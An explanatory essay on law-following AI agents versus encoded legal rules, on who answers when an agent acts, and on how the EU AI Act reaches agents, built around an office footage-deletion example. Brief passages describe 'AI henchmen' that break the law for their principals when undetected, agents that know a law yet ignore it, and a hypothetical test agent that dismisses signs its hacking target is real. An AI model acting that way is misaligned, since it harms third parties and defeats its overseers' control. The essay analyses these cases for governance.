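A law-following agent would find the relevant law, reason about it, track amendments and consult a lawyer in hard cases. In the camera example, it could read the deletion rule and the building's incident log, see that a laptop was stolen and keep the footage. It would also refuse an order to hide a crime by deleting footage. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principals (the people they act for) whenever they expect to get away with it.

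When the law is unclear, the agent might predict how a court would rule. The authors would not let it count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, even if either would change the outcome. They acknowledge that many rules binding the government never come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict. They do not insist on perfect obedience, partly because legal systems may need some disobedience to develop. Slavkovik and colleagues agree on this point, although their proposal starts from norms in software rather than statutes.

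Law-following AI has a clear advantage in coverage, because an encoded system covers only what someone has encoded. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe the manual work of collecting knowledge as the main obstacle to older rule-based systems, which fail when a question falls outside their rules. At the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Julian Padget and Harko Verhagen said they had long considered norms the right technology for capturing human requirements, but had come to find them brittle, hard to write and harder to maintain.

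A language model can attempt any legal question. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time on one benchmark, while models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Those figures are now out of date, and an agent that can look up a statute does not have to recall it. Still, not every law would necessarily bind the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and are unsure how much else to include, so a limit on how long an office may keep camera footage might be left out.

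Encoded rules are more predictable than language models, because the same facts always produce the same answer. If a rule is encoded incorrectly, the mistake also recurs every time, as it would in the faulty New Zealand rebate program. Language models generate their answers probabilistically. Antoine Zimmermann, who works on Web agents in Saint-Étienne, warned at the 2025 seminar that they are prone to misinterpretation and hallucination when they translate regulations, and he prefers to give agents formal policies. He was giving his opinion and did not report an error rate.

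An agent may also understand a law and still not follow it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's 2026 proceedings, developers do not currently know how to build AI systems that reliably act as their principals intend. Better legal reasoning would not solve that problem, and neither would an encoded rule if a language model decides whether to consult it. This is an argument for regimenting the few irreversible actions.

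If the storage agent deletes footage at 73 hours, an auditor can see which conditions the program tested and what values it found. This trace can confirm that the program followed its code, but not that the code matches the law. Bădică and colleagues call such systems glass boxes and language models black boxes, because a model's knowledge is spread across billions of numerical weights. A model's explanation of a decision may be fluent without describing how the model reached it, so auditors would have to rely more on testing its behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it in a high-stakes setting, and having government agents deal only with agents that have passed such tests.

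**Updating.** Once an engineer changes 72 to 48 in an encoded rule, every agent that reads it will apply the new limit, but until then they will keep applying the old one. A law-following agent could read the amended statute on the day it takes effect, but it would need to look up the law each time. As Bădică and colleagues explain, telling a language model a new fact affects only the current session, and retraining it is expensive. The law-following agent therefore depends on a reliable and current source, just as the Web agents do.

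Both routes can also spread an error quickly. A wrong edit to a published norm would reach every agent that uses it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change how all law-following agents interpret a law, so they propose that randomly chosen panels of judges decide such disputes.

The two routes can be combined. Satoh has proposed that a language model translate legal rules and the user's goals into logic, so that a conventional program can work out what follows from them and the model can translate the result back. The translation could still go wrong in the ways Zimmermann describes, but experts could inspect it before any agent acted on it. In the office building, encoded rules could track the 72 hours while a language model collected the incident reports and drafted an answer on whether the footage was necessary. The building manager could read the draft before deciding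 whether to delete the footage.

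## Who answers when an agent acts

If the building manager reads the draft and deletes footage that the police later need, she has to answer for that decision. If the storage agent deletes the footage on its own, she can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame whoever encoded the rule, and they may all be tempted to blame the agent.

### A legal test for people, applied to machines

When a machine does something unexpected, people wonder whether it exercised its own judgment, and in law judgment brings responsibility. In *Machine Capacity of Judgment*, Tamò-Larrieux, Ciortea and Mayer (2022) warn that shifting responsibility from people to machines can be dangerous or misplaced. They also think that existing frameworks give people no transparent way to divide responsibility among everyone involved, and that a better division needs a more detailed account of machine autonomy.

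They borrow the idea of human capacity of judgment, which lawyers use to decide when a person's choices should have legal consequences. Under Article 16 of the Swiss Civil Code, a person has this capacity unless childhood, a mental disorder, intoxication or something similar takes away the ability to act rationally. A person can have this capacity before adulthood. A typical fourteen-year-old needs a parent's consent to take out a loan, but if she smashes a neighbour's window on purpose, Article 19 makes her liable for the damage. An adult can also lose the capacity temporarily through intoxication.

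The 2022 article applies criteria of this kind to artificial agents, so that laypeople and lawyers can distinguish agents by what they can do. Its aim, according to the subtitle, is to make machine intelligence "transparent to end-users". In the office building, the manager might learn from a useful description that the security agent can choose which doors to lock but cannot tell a burglary from a fire drill, so she would know which decisions not to leave to it.

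The analogy with people does not extend to paying damages. A court that finds the fourteen-year-old capable of judgment can order her to pay, but a high grade does not give a machine any money. In their 2024 paper on responsible APR, Guitton and colleagues argue for assigning responsibility because somebody has to compensate the victim and because the prospect of paying makes people careful. Blaming the machine neither compensates the victim nor makes anyone more careful. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this defence in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the case on the responsibility of companies that deploy agents.

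### The same mistake by two agents

A scale from another group helps show how autonomy changes who is to blame. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what remains for the user to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with scales that grade an agent's task performance or its role towards the user. On the five-level scale, an agent at the lowest level does nothing until someone invokes it. At the highest level, users can read a log of the agent's activity but cannot give it input or change its course. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, so a developer can place the same model, with the same tools, anywhere on the scale.

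Suppose the office building has two storage agents that run on the same model. One finds recordings and deletes them when the manager tells it to. The other works overnight, decides for itself which footage is necessary for an investigation and deletes the rest. The manager reads the log in the morning. Each agent deletes the only recording of a theft.

With the first agent, the manager chose to delete the recording and should normally answer for it, unless the agent showed her the wrong one. With the second, she made no decision about the recording. Months earlier, she had chosen to install an agent she could not interrupt, and the supplier had chosen to sell it that way. Responsibility therefore moves back to these earlier human choices, which are harder to find and easier to deny.

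Both agents understand "necessary" equally well because they share a model. The user-based scale measures how much an agent may do alone, while capacity of judgment concerns how well equipped it is to do it. A buyer needs to know both, because a supplier can give a lot of freedom to an agent with poor judgment.

### Whose reading, and how to dispute it

Even an agent that applies its rules perfectly can wrong someone if the rules contain a mistake. In *Mapping the Issues of Automated Legal Systems*, Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and Mayer (2022) listed the problems that encoding regulation can cause for society, working first from the attributes of law that encoding challenges and then from the problems that existing projects raise. They found that the number of problems depends on the type of project, how far the interests of those involved diverge and how much the computer does. An agent that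 acts on a rule without asking anyone is an extreme case of the last factor, so it should be exposed to more of these problems, although the study was about encoded regulation in general.

The most important issue for an agent is who chose its interpretation of the law. Guitton and colleagues describe a dispute over an American overtime law that exempted, among other work, "packing for shipment or distribution", with no comma before "or". Truck drivers argued that the exemption covered packing goods for distribution but not distributing them, and the court agreed. A payroll agent coded with the employer's reading would have underpaid every driver every week, even though nobody in the payroll office had chosen that reading.

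The drivers would also have had trouble finding the mistake. A payslip shows an amount and perhaps a number of hours, but not how a programmer interpreted the exemption, so a driver could only complain that the total looked low.

Guitton and colleagues therefore say a person should have two rights, one to challenge a particular decision and another to challenge the encoding behind it, including any training data. A driver who challenges only her own payslip may get her back pay while the agent keeps underpaying her colleagues. An agent's actions may also fail the framework's test of whether a person can reverse the outcome. An employer can pay missing wages later, but nobody can restore footage that an agent has erased. When an outcome can't be reversed, the right to object is of little use unless the agent gives notice before it acts.

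### The framework as a procedure

The 2024 framework reworks the group's earlier list into 13 types of issue, merging some entries, each with leading questions, an example and ways to reduce the problem. Guitton and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews with practitioners and their own experience of encoding law. They want teams to answer the questions while a project is still an idea, when they can still drop it if an answer is bad, and to return to them regularly after launch.

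Before anyone writes code, the team looks for vague terms, using the independent readings described earlier, and checks whether the program will keep those terms separate so that someone can change them later. It records who instructs the developers and where they turn when in doubt. The researchers suggest practising on surprising cases, such as the missing comma, to make lawyers and programmers less sure of themselves. The team also works out whose jobs the system would replace, whether those people like their work, and whether users could afford the result. Many of the projects the researchers studied had started without any estimate of how much investment they would need to generate a return.

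The law will change, so the framework recommends that developers put the parts most likely to change in separate modules while building, and keep a list of assumptions to recheck. British guidance on office lighting, for example, recommends 500 lux at a colour temperature of 4000 K. A later version might vary these figures by time of day or by the age of the people in the room, and a program that can store only one value for each would need rebuilding.

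The way a law is enforced can change while its text stays the same. Well into the 1970s, Switzerland had a law against unmarried couples living together, but the authorities had stopped enforcing it. An electronic lock that opened only for married couples would have followed the statute but not the way people lived. The framework has no real solution to this, apart from people who notice the change and have the power to update the lock.

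A person should be able to overrule the system while it is in use, and the system should log the reason. If a self-driving car stops at a red light and blocks the controls, the driver cannot go through it in a medical emergency. Guitton and colleagues suggest an override that requires explicit confirmation, or a physical switch that works like a warranty seal, so that the driver knowingly accepts responsibility for breaking the rule.

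The team also tests the interface on representative users and makes clear whether a tool gives official decisions or only simulates them. Ideally, the public and officials use the same tool.

The advice on speed is less convincing. In the authors' example, a robot judge decides a custody dispute within seconds, and they propose delaying the announcement to give the parents time to prepare. A delay may soften the shock, but the decision gets no more scrutiny. The court would also be deceiving the parents if it let them believe that someone had spent the delay thinking about their child.

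The public should have access to the code, the training data and the reasons for each interpretation. A company that wants to protect its software could publish only its interpretive choices, or hire an auditor and publish the result. People also need somewhere neutral to complain, so complaints should go to staff who did not build the system and who have the authority to correct it. The framework describes an insurer that disagrees with its regulator's encoding of a rule but fears raising the matter during an inspection.

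The most instructive example concerns responsibility in a small-claims court, which hires consultants to automate the check on whether claims are formally valid. The consultants design the system and a software firm builds it. The judges leave approval to their clerks, who cannot see the system's reasoning and click "Accept" on nearly everything. The system turns out to have rejected many valid claims and told people to correct their paperwork in the wrong way, and having a human approve every rejection protected no one. An angry citizen complains to the court's president, who confronts a judge, who summons a clerk, and the clerk has nobody left to ask.

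The authors propose putting one person in charge of each part of such a project: the encoding, the input data, the implementation and the outcome. Each person would define what counts as a mistake in their part and make sure the team prevents it.

### What the team would have to write down

The table applies the framework to the rule that the office building must delete footage after 72 hours unless an investigation needs it. The entries are invented.

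| What to record | Entry for the camera rule |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | Age runs from the end of a recording. "Necessary" means that the security manager has said so. One reviewer wanted to require a police case number. |
| Responsible people | Encoding: the company lawyer. Input data: the security manager. Implementation: the supplier's lead engineer. Outcome: the building manager. |
| Assumptions | The limit is still 72 hours, and no newer rule overrides it. The lawyer checks every quarter. |
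| Overrides | Who stopped a deletion, when and why. |
| Objections | One form for a particular recording and another for the rule itself. Someone outside the project reviews both. |
| Later evaluation | Which problems the team foresaw, which it missed, and what it changed. |

None of this is technically difficult. A busy team would probably leave out the reviewer's dissent, though it would be the most useful entry to an employee whose laptop was stolen an hour before the deadline.

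Guitton and colleagues had evaluated the framework only in a workshop with experts when they published it. They planned further studies in which participants would find examples of each issue, assess one project against one issue, and use the framework to design an encoding of an existing statute. These studies could show whether people understand the framework's questions, but finding out whether it prevents wrong decisions would require following real projects. Guitton and colleagues ask teams that use the framework to publish their evaluations.

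### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The framework is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. Although the Act has no category for agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that they meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes inferring from inputs how to produce outputs. An agent that consults human-written benefits rules and chooses its own actions meets that definition, but a benefits calculator that only executes those rules probably does not.

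Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. An agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk, while one that adjusts radiators almost certainly is not. A customer who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the legal duties of its provider, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains. An employer who turned the radiator agent into a tool for assessing staff could be in this position. The original provider would then have to help with documentation and testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way.

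The Act divides duties among the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the finished system and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, including a way to override or stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people with the training and authority to act. If the small-claims court's system counted as high-risk, clerks who could only click "Accept" would not be enough. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly require deployers to put into practice the oversight measures that providers have to specify.

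They also doubt that a stop button is enough for an agent. Somebody has to anticipate when to press it, and reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to.

The Act lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions demand an explanation of the system's role and complain to a national authority. It does not let them sue, though other EU laws may. These rights cover part of what Tamò-Larrieux and her co-authors want, but neither seems designed for someone who accepts that the system worked as intended and disputes how a programmer interpreted the law.

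In June 2026, EU lawmakers also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Encoded rules would help a little, because an auditor could check which version an agent used, but they would not explain why the agent chose a particular plan.

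### Several agents and several companies

Suppose the storage agent runs on one company's model and another company's software. It deletes footage because a security contractor's agent reported that an investigation was over, but the contractor's agent had relied on an outdated entry in an outside case-tracking service. Each company can show that its own part worked as designed.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a many-hands problem, in which no participant has a complete view of the risk. The Act divides roles on the assumption that companies further down the chain can manage risks with the information others pass to them. A supplier of tools such as the case-tracking service may count as neither a model provider nor a system provider, so its responsibilities may depend largely on contracts. The duty to report a serious incident depends on establishing a causal link to the system, which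 is difficult when the harm came from several systems interacting. As a starting point, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one body, such as the EU's AI Office, pool the information companies already report.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave permission had the right to do so. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap" and proposes registering every agent to an identified legal person, though it lists empirical validation among its open questions. The victim could use the register to find out whom to approach, but the register alone would not settle how to divide the blame between the contractor and the case-tracking service. The four responsible people in Guitton and colleagues' framework face a similar limit, since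 a court's president can appoint them within one project but has no such power over another company's staff.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including a July incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Tamò-Larrieux and her co-authors don't claim that their work covers agents that break into other companies' systems, but a hypothetical case shows a limit of encoded rules. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills and tells it that the target is a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet, and the agent dismisses signs that the target is real. A rule against unauthorised access, even correctly interpreted, would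 stop the agent only if it recognised that the system belonged to someone who had not agreed to the test. A working network barrier would stop the agent whether or not it recognised this, and the developer's staff are responsible for configuring that barrier.
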